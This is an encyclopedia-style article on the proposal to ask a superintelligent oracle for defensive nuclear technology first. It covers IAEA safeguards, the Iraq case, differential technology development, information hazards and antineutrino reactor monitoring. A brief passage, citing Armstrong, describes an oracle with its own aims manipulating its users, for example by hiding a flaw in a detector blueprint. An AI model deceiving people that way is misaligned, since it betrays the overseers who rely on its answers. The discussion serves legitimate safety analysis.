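# Defensive nuclear technology as the first answers from a superintelligent oracle

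## Background: nuclear safeguards, oracles and the idea of answering defensive questions first

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A superintelligent oracle would be far better than the best human experts in almost every field. People could ask it for technology that no laboratory can build today, and some of its answers would be dangerous to know. Nuclear technology is a hard case because the physics that helps an inspector find a hidden plant is closely related to the physics that helps a government hide one. One proposal is for the people in charge of the oracle to ask first for protective nuclear technology, such as reactor monitors, more exact accounts of plutonium and uranium, ways to verify a warhead without learning its design, and fuels that are hard to turn into weapons. They would postpone questions with more dangerous answers,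 perhaps permanently. How much the protective answers could add depends on how inspectors control nuclear material now and where that control has failed.

### Why control centres on material

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a runaway chain reaction in which neutrons split heavy nuclei. Only a few materials can sustain one, and in practice a state that wants a weapon needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Enrichment plants raise that share, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear industry around the world, classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it when uranium-238, the common isotope, absorbs a neutron and then decays. The plutonium stays inside intensely radioactive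 spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.

Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium usually takes large plants, tonnes of feed and years of work, and it leaves signs that outsiders can look for, such as buildings, purchases of special equipment and stray particles. Turning the material into a weapon is much quicker. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022 edition) gives estimates of "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn material into the metal components of a weapon if it had already built the conversion plant, rehearsed the process and tested the non-nuclear parts. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. Control has centred on the material because an inspector who waited for signs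 of final assembly would have only days to act, and because the basic design of a simple weapon is some eighty years old.

Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which one bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts include material lost in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors use them in planning to determine how small a loss they must be able to detect.

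The timeliness goals fix how soon they must notice it. The traditional goals are one month, three months and one year, and they follow the conversion times roughly:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds or mixtures | One month |
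| The same materials in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* examines the IAEA rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, on the cautious assumption that the state has everything else ready. The match is loosest for plutonium metal, where it matters most, because the one-month detection goal is three or four times the estimated conversion time. Inspectors could meet that goal and still learn that a state had taken metal from a store only after it had finished the weapon components. A better instrument does not by itself close this gap, because somebody has to read it often enough and other governments have to be able to respond in the days that remain.

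### What inspectors do at declared sites

The legal basis for most of this work is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, under which all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states renounce nuclear weapons. Each state that renounces them must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. The five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer some of their civil facilities for inspection. A few states outside the treaty accept safeguards only on particular facilities or materials.

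Safeguards at a declared facility, meaning a site that a state has reported to the IAEA, work much like an audit. The operator describes the plant's design, keeps accounts of all nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and reports them through the government. Inspectors compare these accounts with what they find. If the material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, they can count the items, check their identity and measure a selection to check for dummies. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to verify because inspectors have to weigh and sample them, and every measurement has some error. Between visits, cameras and tamper-revealing seals show whether anyone has moved or opened what the inspectors have already checked. Inspectors also collect samples that may contain traces of work the operator did not report.

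Inspectors at a declared site mainly look for diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use by the state that holds it. A state might take a whole significant quantity at once, which the timeliness goals are meant to catch. It might also take small amounts over many months, hoping that measurement error will hide the losses. Inspectors can detect this only by carefully balancing the whole plant's material over a long period.

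The IAEA's safeguards work is modest in scale for its purpose. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports figures for 2025 from a video shown at the symposium's opening that November: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals. The IAEA says its inspectors covered over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. That averages little more than two visits a year to each place, though inspectors go far more often to plants that handle plutonium than to a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium.

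### Iraq and the undeclared facility

All of this assumes that inspectors know where the material is, and in Iraq before 1991 they did not. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969 and had declared its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where the IAEA carried out routine inspections. After the Gulf War a special team of inspectors got much wider access. According to a 1992 account in the IAEA's Bulletin, the declared facilities at Tuwaitha were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest, but national intelligence services held the little firm information that existed, and they now passed on edited versions. One of the team's first tasks was to trace a suspected enrichment programme, and that year's inspections uncovered a secret effort to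 build a bomb, run by officials who knew IAEA practice well.

Safeguards failed in Iraq because inspectors in practice checked only what Iraq had told them about, although its agreement covered all its nuclear material. Their seals and cameras could have worked perfectly at the declared reactors without revealing work in the buildings next door. The IAEA calls such work an undeclared facility or activity, and finding it requires methods other than auditing, including satellite images, trade data, tips from intelligence services, samples of dust and vegetation, and the right to go and look. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* recounts how the discovery of Iraq's undeclared work began a five-year reappraisal of the whole system. North Korea added to the pressure for change in 1992, when inspectors found that its declarations did not match their measurements.

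Some changes to safeguards needed no new treaty text. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A wider programme, begun in 1993, aimed to let the IAEA judge whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of its measures went beyond what existing agreements allowed, so on 15 May 1997 the board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a new agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access in states that accept it.

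At the end of each year, the IAEA concludes that *all* nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities if it has enough evidence from both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Elsewhere, it can draw a conclusion only about declared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that 75 states received the wider conclusion for 2024, and that 31 states with comprehensive agreements still had no Additional Protocol in force.

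In the oracle proposal, "defensive" therefore covers two kinds of technology. A perfect way to measure plutonium would make diversion from a declared plant much riskier, but it would not have helped in Iraq. A sensor able to detect a hidden enrichment plant from far away could have revealed Iraq's programme before 1991. However, the physics of such a sensor is much less favourable, and the knowledge behind it is of more interest to a state with something to hide.

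### Why anyone would want an oracle

The idea of an AI that only answers questions began as a safety measure. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to think machine intelligence would stop at the human level. A system well beyond that level would have great power to steer the future toward whatever goals it had, and its makers might have got those goals wrong. Giving a machine the right goals had proved harder than expected, so the paper considers a restriction that might work even if the goals were flawed. The system would only answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Armstrong and his colleagues judged that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

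Part of the remaining danger comes from the oracle itself. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) argued that an oracle with its own aims would have reason to manipulate its users through its answers, since it could affect the world only through their actions. A blueprint for a detector could contain a flaw that served the oracle's aims, and the engineers who built the detector might never notice.

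The other part of the risk would remain even if the oracle were honest and had no aims, because correct answers are useful to whoever holds them. Somebody who asks how to recognise a small enrichment plant from its emissions also learns which emissions such a plant must suppress to avoid detection. Answers can leak, or the people who control the oracle can change their minds about how to use it. Confining the oracle does not protect against this, because the risk comes from the answers people built it to give.

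No such oracle exists, but AI agents can already do some of the work it would do. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars, although the researchers knew of no notable breakthrough in the field by an autonomous agent. Agents do less well on whole projects. In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) set them 56 research tasks that ran from the literature search to a finished manuscript, and the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27.4 per cent of its attempts. Developing a new kind of detector would require both calculation and the ability to complete whole projects, and only calculation is near the level the proposal assumes.

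### Defence before offence

The idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters is older than the oracle literature. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on a commercially attractive technology will probably fail in a world of many independent powers, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in which order. He proposed "differential technological development" (now also called differential technology development), which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology this meant developing vaccines, drugs and sensors before new pathogens. For molecular-scale machines it meant having defences in place before many powers could build weapons. Bostrom also counted superintelligence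 among the technologies worth having early, partly because it would shorten the vulnerable period between a new weapon and the defence against it. Asking a superintelligent oracle for defensive answers first combines differential development with the early use of superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons fit his argument imperfectly. He was pessimistic about bans only for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants, and a bomb programme has so far needed both. Safeguards can work because of these needs. Defensive answers about nuclear technology would strengthen a control system that already detects some violations, which is easier than inventing one. By the same reasoning, the most harmful answer an oracle could give would be a way to build a nuclear weapon without scarce material or conspicuous plants.

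Bostrom added that developments helping attack and defence equally are neutral for security unless countries identified as responsible make them first. Scholars of international relations discuss such effects in terms of the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. In proliferation, this balance also includes the relative ease of hiding a weapons programme and finding it.

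A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this balance can shift. Suppose inspectors and intelligence services together have a probability *p* of discovering a hidden programme in any one year, and the programme needs *T* years to make its material. If the years are independent, the programme escapes discovery with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *T* at five years, that is about 59 per cent. Detection-enhancing technology, which makes secret nuclear activity easier to find, raises *p*; at 30 per cent, the chance of escape falls to about 17 per cent. But if the same answers also help the hider finish in eighteen months, the chance of escape returns to about 59 per cent. Proliferation-enabling technology, which makes weapons easier to acquire or to acquire in secret, can thus cancel a defensive gain by shortening *T* or lowering *p*. A fuel that is hard to convert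 helps the inspectors by lengthening *T*.

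## Four views of putting defensive answers first

Most arguments that bear on the oracle proposal come from writing on other subjects, such as research funding, inspection, espionage or arms control. They still apply, because an oracle would supply on request what laboratories now supply slowly. One view holds that defence should come first because people can choose the order in which technologies arrive, and detection needs a head start. The other three views are that inspectors lack access and money more than ideas, that whoever learns how to find a hidden programme also learns how to hide one, and that the word "defensive" misdescribes much of the technology.

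### Choosing the order of arrival

Bostrom's case for speeding up defences began from the weakness of bans. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* makes that point more precise with Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. If that is right, a ban can only buy time. Sandberg, a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracles, reviewed past attempts at control, from Canada's long prohibition of margarine to the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, and found that none was fully effective. Bans can work where a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Nuclear weapons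 have so far remained under control even though the general secrets of making them have spread.

On this view, people have more control over the order in which technologies arrive. Many develop slowly and independently of one another, and some go unused for a long time because nobody invests in them. Sandberg saw no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thought the opposite order would have spared the Americas their great epidemics.

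*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) advises governments and research funders to apply the idea across a whole portfolio of technologies. It describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and the nuclear proposal has examples of each. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology or make it harder to misuse. Sandberg includes trustworthy verification methods among them, so better material accounting and warhead verification belong here. Defensive technologies lower the danger without changing its source, as a sensor for hidden enrichment plants would. Substitutes do the same job at less risk, as fuels that are hard to turn into weapons might. The paper's first version adds that the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters here because nuclear weapons are already eighty years old.

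Sandberg illustrates the method with encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are racing to deploy resistant systems before one exists. He adds that for such efforts to succeed, the protective technology should act directly on the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and it should improve a technical core that already exists. Nuclear safeguards meet these conditions better than most fields, since inspectors already use seals, cameras and measuring instruments whose performance they can test.

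The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection in particular needs a head start. The tools that help a secret programme, such as general-purpose AI, 3D printing and simulation software, improve steadily because companies sell them for other purposes. Detection has no comparable market and has advanced in bursts, usually after a crisis. Cold War fears led to the American CORONA spy satellites, the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network led to better analysis of trade data. Because a defence that waits for the next crisis comes late, Allison and Herzog want large investments early. In their model, when the dangerous tools improve quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size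 does. They propose a "Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative", in which governments, inspectorates and technology companies would fund new sensors, deploy them without the usual delays and search for new routes to a bomb before a state uses them.

They also expect good detection to change what governments attempt. A state that wants the option of a bomb tends to stay within the law if it expects to be caught, and to build up civil expertise that would shorten a later weapons programme. It is more likely to build in secret if it expects to escape notice. Detection may therefore do much of its good by discouraging secret programmes, before it has found any.

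Defensive work also has the practical advantage that it doesn't need everyone's permission. Suppose ten funders independently consider a project, and each has a 20 per cent chance of backing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If the project is dangerous and all ten ought to refuse, one will probably back it anyway, a problem Sandberg calls the unilateralist curse. But a useful detector will probably get built even though most funders misjudge it. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, draws the same contrast between speeding up good applications, which one actor can often do alone, and delaying dangerous ones, which may need consensus. It recommends making the most important applications among the first to receive large amounts of automated research. The oracle proposal goes further by asking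 for defensive answers before any others.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the idea in a 2023 essay as "d/acc". The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. In a sequel, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described the aim as building technology that shifts the offence-defence balance toward defence without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks these two goals belong together because free and democratic societies do best where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. He thinks holding technology back can work for a while, as it has so far with nuclear non-proliferation, but not forever, because whoever cheats most discreetly gets ahead.

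The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, there is no time to build all the good defences, so somebody must also slow down dangerous technology. Buterin replied by looking for ways to gain time. He preferred to start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he favoured a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The holders of an oracle who postponed asking it dangerous questions would gain time in a similar way, and would use that time for the defensive answers.

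Buterin would still have reason to distrust such an oracle, since it would concentrate great power in a few hands. For his 2023 essay, he asked his Twitter followers nine times whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade or monopolised by one group, naming a different kind of group each time. A majority always chose delay, though Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers tend to already like alternatives to central control. An argument about which questions the oracle should answer first cannot settle who should hold it. Other supporters of differential development are more comfortable with a central body. Forethought, for instance, recommends in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* that any joint international AI project deliberately speed up helpful capabilities.

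### Inspectors short of access, money and mandate

Many people who work in safeguards doubt that a shortage of ideas holds inspectors back. An inspector can enter a site only on terms that its government has accepted. The team that uncovered Iraq's programme in 1991 succeeded because Iraq had lost a war and was forced to let inspectors in. A state that refuses the Additional Protocol could also refuse a better sensor. Even if an oracle answered every technical question about detection, inspectors might still be unable to enter a site.

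Allison and Herzog supply much of the evidence for this position, even though they want better detectors. They write that promising methods may go unused for years while governments object on grounds of sovereignty, companies protect commercial secrets, and agencies complete their validation procedures. Detector development is underfunded, and a handful of states pay for a system that protects everyone. Each of these obstacles arises after the invention, so an oracle that speeds up invention would leave more methods waiting to be used.

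Sandberg judges that nuclear control has historically depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions. He also describes military resistance to permissive action links, safety locks that require a code before a nuclear weapon will work. The United States began to install them in the 1960s. The order was clear, but resentful military units delayed for many years, and some may have set the code to a row of zeros.

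A simple calculation shows why the practitioners put access first. Let *c* be the share of a country's possible sites and activities that inspectors can observe in a year, and *d* the chance that their instruments detect a hidden programme if it falls within that share. The yearly chance of discovery is then roughly *c* × *d*. With invented values of 20 per cent for *c* and 50 per cent for *d*, the result is 10 per cent. A perfect instrument would raise it only to 20 per cent, because inspectors would still observe just a fifth of the sites and activities. Full access with the old instrument would raise it to 50 per cent. Where *c* is small, diplomats who negotiate more access may therefore do more than an oracle that designs a better instrument. To change the practitioners' minds, an oracle would need to design something that raised *c*, such as a sensor that works from outside the country's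 borders or an instrument cheap enough to put everywhere.

### Detection knowledge as shared knowledge

The next view is that excellent answers could themselves be dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information is true, this risk remains even with an honest oracle.

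Bostrom classifies information hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable developer can work out the details from it, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which facts matter, even if those facts are already published. An adversary has to search a huge number of possible methods, so anything that narrows the search helps. Bostrom concludes that the better a defender concentrates on its own greatest weaknesses, the more useful its findings are to an attacker. Secrecy only partly solves this problem, since an adversary who notices an effort to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

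A request for better ways to find a hidden enrichment plant creates all of these hazards. The detector's design and sensitivity are data, and the principle behind it is an idea. An oracle would need to list the gaps in the present system before it could fill them, and that list would show a government where to look first. Inspectors would have to build, test and deploy the detector, while a government that only wanted to avoid a weakness might need only its description.

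A leader may not be able to stay ahead by asking the oracle again. Bostrom considers the same strategy in military research, where a leader can reason that its discoveries will leak but that it can always produce new ones. He thinks this reasoning can fail if secrets leak faster as the gap between leader and follower grows. If nobody can keep more than about one generation of technology secret, new generations do not lengthen the lead, and faster invention only brings both sides to more dangerous levels sooner. If there is also a limit to how good a technology can get, the leader eventually runs out of improvements and the others catch up. Bostrom's argument is strongest in a case like this one, where an oracle could produce many generations of detectors within months.

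Sandberg's account of the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev shows how hard it is to foresee such a transfer. In the 1960s Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing stealth aircraft. The censors' job was to spot military uses and they missed this one, so the people who release an oracle's answers could miss one too.

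Governments already behave as if detection knowledge were shared knowledge. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that states often hold intelligence about other states' nuclear violations but hesitate to reveal it because that would expose how they obtained it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, examines the same difficulty for the inspected state. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but what it reveals may also help an enemy plan an attack, and states that fear this refuse inspection.

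### Sensors and fuels that are not only defensive

The remaining objection concerns the word "defensive" itself. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about risks from technology, argued in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that one person's offensive technology is another's defensive one. He had noticed that thoughtful, well-informed people disagreed about whether an invention was "obviously" defensive or "obviously" offensive. One of his examples is the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Such a shield would protect the country that had it, but it would also weaken mutual deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back. A country that could block retaliation would be freer to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might do something rash. Even vaccines, which Nielsen thinks are protective on balance,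 can help an attacker who immunises his own side and denies the vaccine to others.

Two parts of the nuclear proposal could also increase nuclear risks. An instrument that helps an inspector count or locate warheads could help a military planner target them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensing and more accurate missiles are already making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable to a first strike. A fuel considered "proliferation-resistant" could be used to justify building reactors in countries that have none. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes.

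Supporters of defensive acceleration concede part of this. Buterin wrote in 2023 that any sorting of technologies would be imperfect, and he gave nuclear weapons as an example that favours offence and nuclear power as one that is "offense-defense-neutral". Nielsen replied that classification would be very difficult, since most technologies can serve both offence and defence and many nuclear-armed countries describe their weapons as defensive. He found it clearer, though still hard, to ask whose interest a technology serves. He still thought people should try to classify technologies, and in 2024 he proposed that they regularly reassess each line of work and seek independent opinions from varied sources, because funders were already giving out money based on the label.

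### Where the views agree and conflict

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. Someone can believe both that defensive questions should come first and that inspectors lack access, as Allison and Herzog do. A person with both beliefs might first ask an oracle for a cheaper and simpler instrument, or one that a suspicious government could accept because it reveals nothing else about the site, rather than the most sensitive instrument possible. Nielsen has doubts about the label, but he thinks it at least plausible that humanity will have to use superintelligence for protective work. If his doubts are justified, the people in charge would have to judge each question separately instead of approving "nuclear defence" as a category.

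The shortage of access and the danger of shared knowledge could also both be real problems, and together they make the strongest case against the proposal. If new methods wait years for approval while anyone can act on them at once to hide something, each defensive answer helps those with something to hide first, and might make matters worse before inspectors have any new instruments in the field. The natural remedy is to keep the answers secret until the instruments are ready, but an international inspectorate will find it hard to accuse a state with evidence from a device it cannot explain.

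The views conflict directly over whether knowledge about detection favours whoever looks or whoever hides. Each answer may be true of different methods, but both cannot be true of the same one. The views also conflict over how much time postponing questions can gain. Nielsen thinks that if there are "recipes for ruin", simple ways to make something that threatens civilisation, the only sensible policy may be never to learn them. He considers defensive acceleration a good start but says it does not explain how to stay ignorant. The oracle proposal at least tries to, by leaving some questions unasked, but it would work only if every holder of such a machine showed the same restraint.

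Five questions of fact and judgement decide how much weight each position deserves:

- **How much can detection improve?** An oracle can design a better detector, but it cannot make a hidden reactor emit more particles or a small plant use more uranium. If existing instruments are already close to the physical limits, asking for better ones does little good, and the harm from sharing the knowledge is small too.
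- **Would inspectors use the improvement?** The answer depends on money, on the consent of the inspected state and on how long approval takes. If useful methods have regularly waited years for these reasons, the practitioners are right that an oracle would speed up the wrong stage.
- **Does knowledge of a detection method teach evasion?** It teaches little where nobody can suppress the signal, as with the antineutrinos that reactors give off and that no practical shield stops. It teaches more where a careful operator can reduce the signal or imitate something innocent.
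- **Would a defensive lead last, and whom would it favour?** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive acceleration as a general strategy because it would have to block every weapon of mass destruction, although it might still avert some risks. In the nuclear case, a lasting lead could protect everyone, or it could mainly help the few states that own the best sensors. Allison and Herzog add that a sudden leap in detection might make a state with a secret programme give up, but might also make it race openly for a bomb.
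- **Can people sort the questions and check the answers?** Sandberg expects anticipation to be easiest when the risk follows from a technology's defining features, when improvements come in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. An oracle's answers could arrive in very large steps, and people would have to judge them without the years of experience that usually accompany a new instrument.

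## Monitoring reactors with antineutrinos, and the limits physics sets

How much an oracle could improve detection depends partly on the signal, which physicists understand unusually well for reactors. A reactor that makes plutonium has to split atoms, and the fragments emit antineutrinos, which pass through concrete, rock and the whole Earth almost undisturbed. Nearly all of them also pass through detectors unnoticed, so a useful detector has to be very large or close to the reactor. The Soviet physicists Mikaelyan and Borovoi proposed monitoring reactors with antineutrinos in 1978, and experiments since then make it possible to distinguish engineering obstacles from physical ones.

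### How fission becomes a pair of flashes

A uranium or plutonium nucleus that splits usually leaves two fragments with too many neutrons to be stable. They become stable through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. Each fragment decays three times on average, so one fission releases about six antineutrinos, according to *Colloquium*, a review of neutrino detectors in nuclear security by Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020). Most of these decays happen within about a minute, so the emission closely tracks the reactor's power.

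Nearly all reactor experiments detect antineutrinos through inverse beta decay. An antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus, which is a single proton, and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron. The positron stops within about a centimetre and annihilates with an electron. In a scintillator, a material that glows when charged particles cross it, this produces a flash whose brightness gives the antineutrino's energy. The neutron slows down by bouncing off other hydrogen nuclei and travels a few centimetres before a nucleus absorbs it. Builders usually add gadolinium or lithium-6 to the scintillator, because both absorb slow neutrons readily and release energy that makes a second flash.

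The second flash follows the first by 10 to 200 millionths of a second and occurs 5 to 15 cm away. Natural radioactivity rarely produces such a pair except by coincidence. Cosmic rays are a bigger problem, because a fast neutron from a cosmic-ray collision can knock a proton loose, which makes the first flash, and then be absorbed, which makes the second. Inverse beta decay also requires an antineutrino with at least 1.8 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, and about three quarters of a reactor's antineutrinos have less.

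### Estimating the count

The expected count depends on the number of fissions, the size of the detector and the distance between them:

events per second = *ε* × *N* × *σ* × *R* / (4π*L*²)

Here *R* is the number of fissions per second, *N* is the number of free protons in the detector, and *ε* is the share of interactions that the detector records. The antineutrinos leave equally in all directions, so at a distance *L* they have spread over a sphere of area 4π*L*². The cross-section *σ* is the effective target area that one proton presents to the antineutrinos from one fission. It is about 6 × 10^−47 square metres, because each fission releases six antineutrinos and the cross-section for each is about 10^−47 square metres.

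The Double Chooz experiment in the French Ardennes provides a check on the formula. *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues, 2025) describes its near detector, which stood on average 400 m from two reactor cores, each producing 4.25 gigawatts (GW) of heat. A fission releases about 3.2 × 10^−11 joules, so the two cores together produce about 2.7 × 10^20 fissions per second. The detector held 32.9 cubic metres of scintillator in two nested volumes. Scintillating oil contains nearly as much hydrogen per cubic metre as water, roughly 6.5 × 10^28 nuclei, so *N* is about 2.1 × 10^30. Together these protons present a target of only 1.3 × 10^−16 square metres, while the antineutrinos have spread over two million square metres. The formula gives 0.017 interactions per second, or about 1,400 a day.

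The near detector recorded about 900 events a day at full power, which implies an efficiency of about 63 per cent. That is plausible, because neutrons escape, the selection rules reject some genuine pairs, and the detector records nothing for a moment after a cosmic-ray muon passes. The efficiency is inferred from the comparison, so the check confirms the formula only roughly. The dependence on distance is easier to test. An identical detector 1.05 km away recorded about 140 events a day, and inverse-square scaling from the near detector gives 130.

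### Telling plutonium from uranium

A detector can measure more than power because *σ* differs between fuels. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 split into different mixtures of fragments, and uranium's fragments emit more antineutrinos above the 1.8 MeV threshold, especially at high energies. A fission of uranium-235 therefore yields about 1.5 times as many detectable events as a fission of plutonium-239. In a reactor that starts with fresh low-enriched uranium, plutonium builds up and accounts for a growing share of the fissions, so the count falls even at constant power.

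If a tenth of the fissions shift from uranium-235 to plutonium-239, the relative signal drops by only about 3 per cent, from 1.5 to 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.45. The random scatter in a count of *n* events is about √*n*, so inspectors would need some 10,000 events to measure the rate to within 1 per cent. A cut in power would also lower the count, but by the same proportion at every energy, while a shift to plutonium removes a larger share of the high-energy events. With enough data, inspectors can use the energy spectrum to tell the two apart. If their detector measures only the total count, they need an independent record of the reactor's power.

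### Detectors beside reactors

Physicists first detected neutrinos in the 1950s, at a reactor that made plutonium for American weapons. The first experiments in using them to monitor a reactor came in the 1980s at the Rovno power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Physicists put half a tonne of scintillator in an underground gallery about 20 m from the core and recorded almost 1,000 events a day. They could tell quickly whether the reactor was on, follow its power and, over 300 days, measure the decline in events caused by plutonium. From 2003 a team from two American weapons laboratories tried a simpler instrument at San Onofre in California. It held 0.6 tonnes of scintillator, also in a gallery 20 m from the core, and ran unattended until 2008. It recorded about 500 events a day, enough to follow the same changes.

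Both galleries had a thick layer of material overhead that stopped many cosmic rays. A detector that worked at ground level could go to many more sites, but early attempts had little success. Bernstein and colleagues describe a Japanese plastic detector that gave only a weak hint of whether the reactor was on, with more than fifteen background events for each antineutrino event. A small American prototype in a shipping container detected no reactor signal. The PROSPECT experiment then reached a signal about equal to its background beside a research reactor, with almost no cover overhead. It used four tonnes of lithium-doped liquid, divided into segments. Another group put an 80 kg plastic detector in a road-legal trailer, parked it at a power reactor and measured the antineutrino spectrum over several months.

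Solid plastic suits mobile detectors, and newer plastics also help to identify particles. Benevides Rodrigues, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator*, built a 60 kg instrument from 36 lithium-doped bars, each half a metre long with a light sensor at either end. They measured its background above ground for 43 days and simulated the signal it would receive 25 m from a reactor with 2.9 GW of heat. The daily totals depend on how strictly the analysis selects events:

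| Requirements added step by step | Simulated signal per day | Measured background per day |
|---|---|---|
| Two flashes close in time and place | 70 | 9,324 |
| Pulse shapes that fit a positron and a captured neutron | 63 | 673 |
| Energies that fit the positron's annihilation | 52 | 356 |
| Gamma rays on opposite sides of the positron | 12 | 35 |

The pulse-shape test removes 93 per cent of the background and about a tenth of the signal, because light from a proton struck by a fast neutron fades more slowly than light from a positron. The last requirement gives the cleanest sample but discards more than three quarters of the remaining signal, which worsens the overall precision. With the first three requirements, Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues expect to need about three days of data to confirm that a reactor has switched on or off. That forecast has not yet been tested beside a reactor.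 The same research programme is developing the Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator, which *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes as about a tonne of segmented plastic in a shielded mobile enclosure. A study called Nu Tools used interviews to examine the separate question of whether inspectors want such an instrument.

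### Smaller detectors and fainter sources

Coherent scattering, in which an antineutrino bounces off a whole nucleus, might allow much smaller detectors. The chance of scattering grows roughly with the square of the number of neutrons in the nucleus. For germanium or xenon, the rate per kilogram is about a hundred times that of inverse beta decay, and the antineutrino needs no minimum energy. The only trace is the recoil of the nucleus, which is so slight that physicists first observed the scattering at a reactor only in 2025, in the CONUS+ experiment at Leibstadt in Switzerland.

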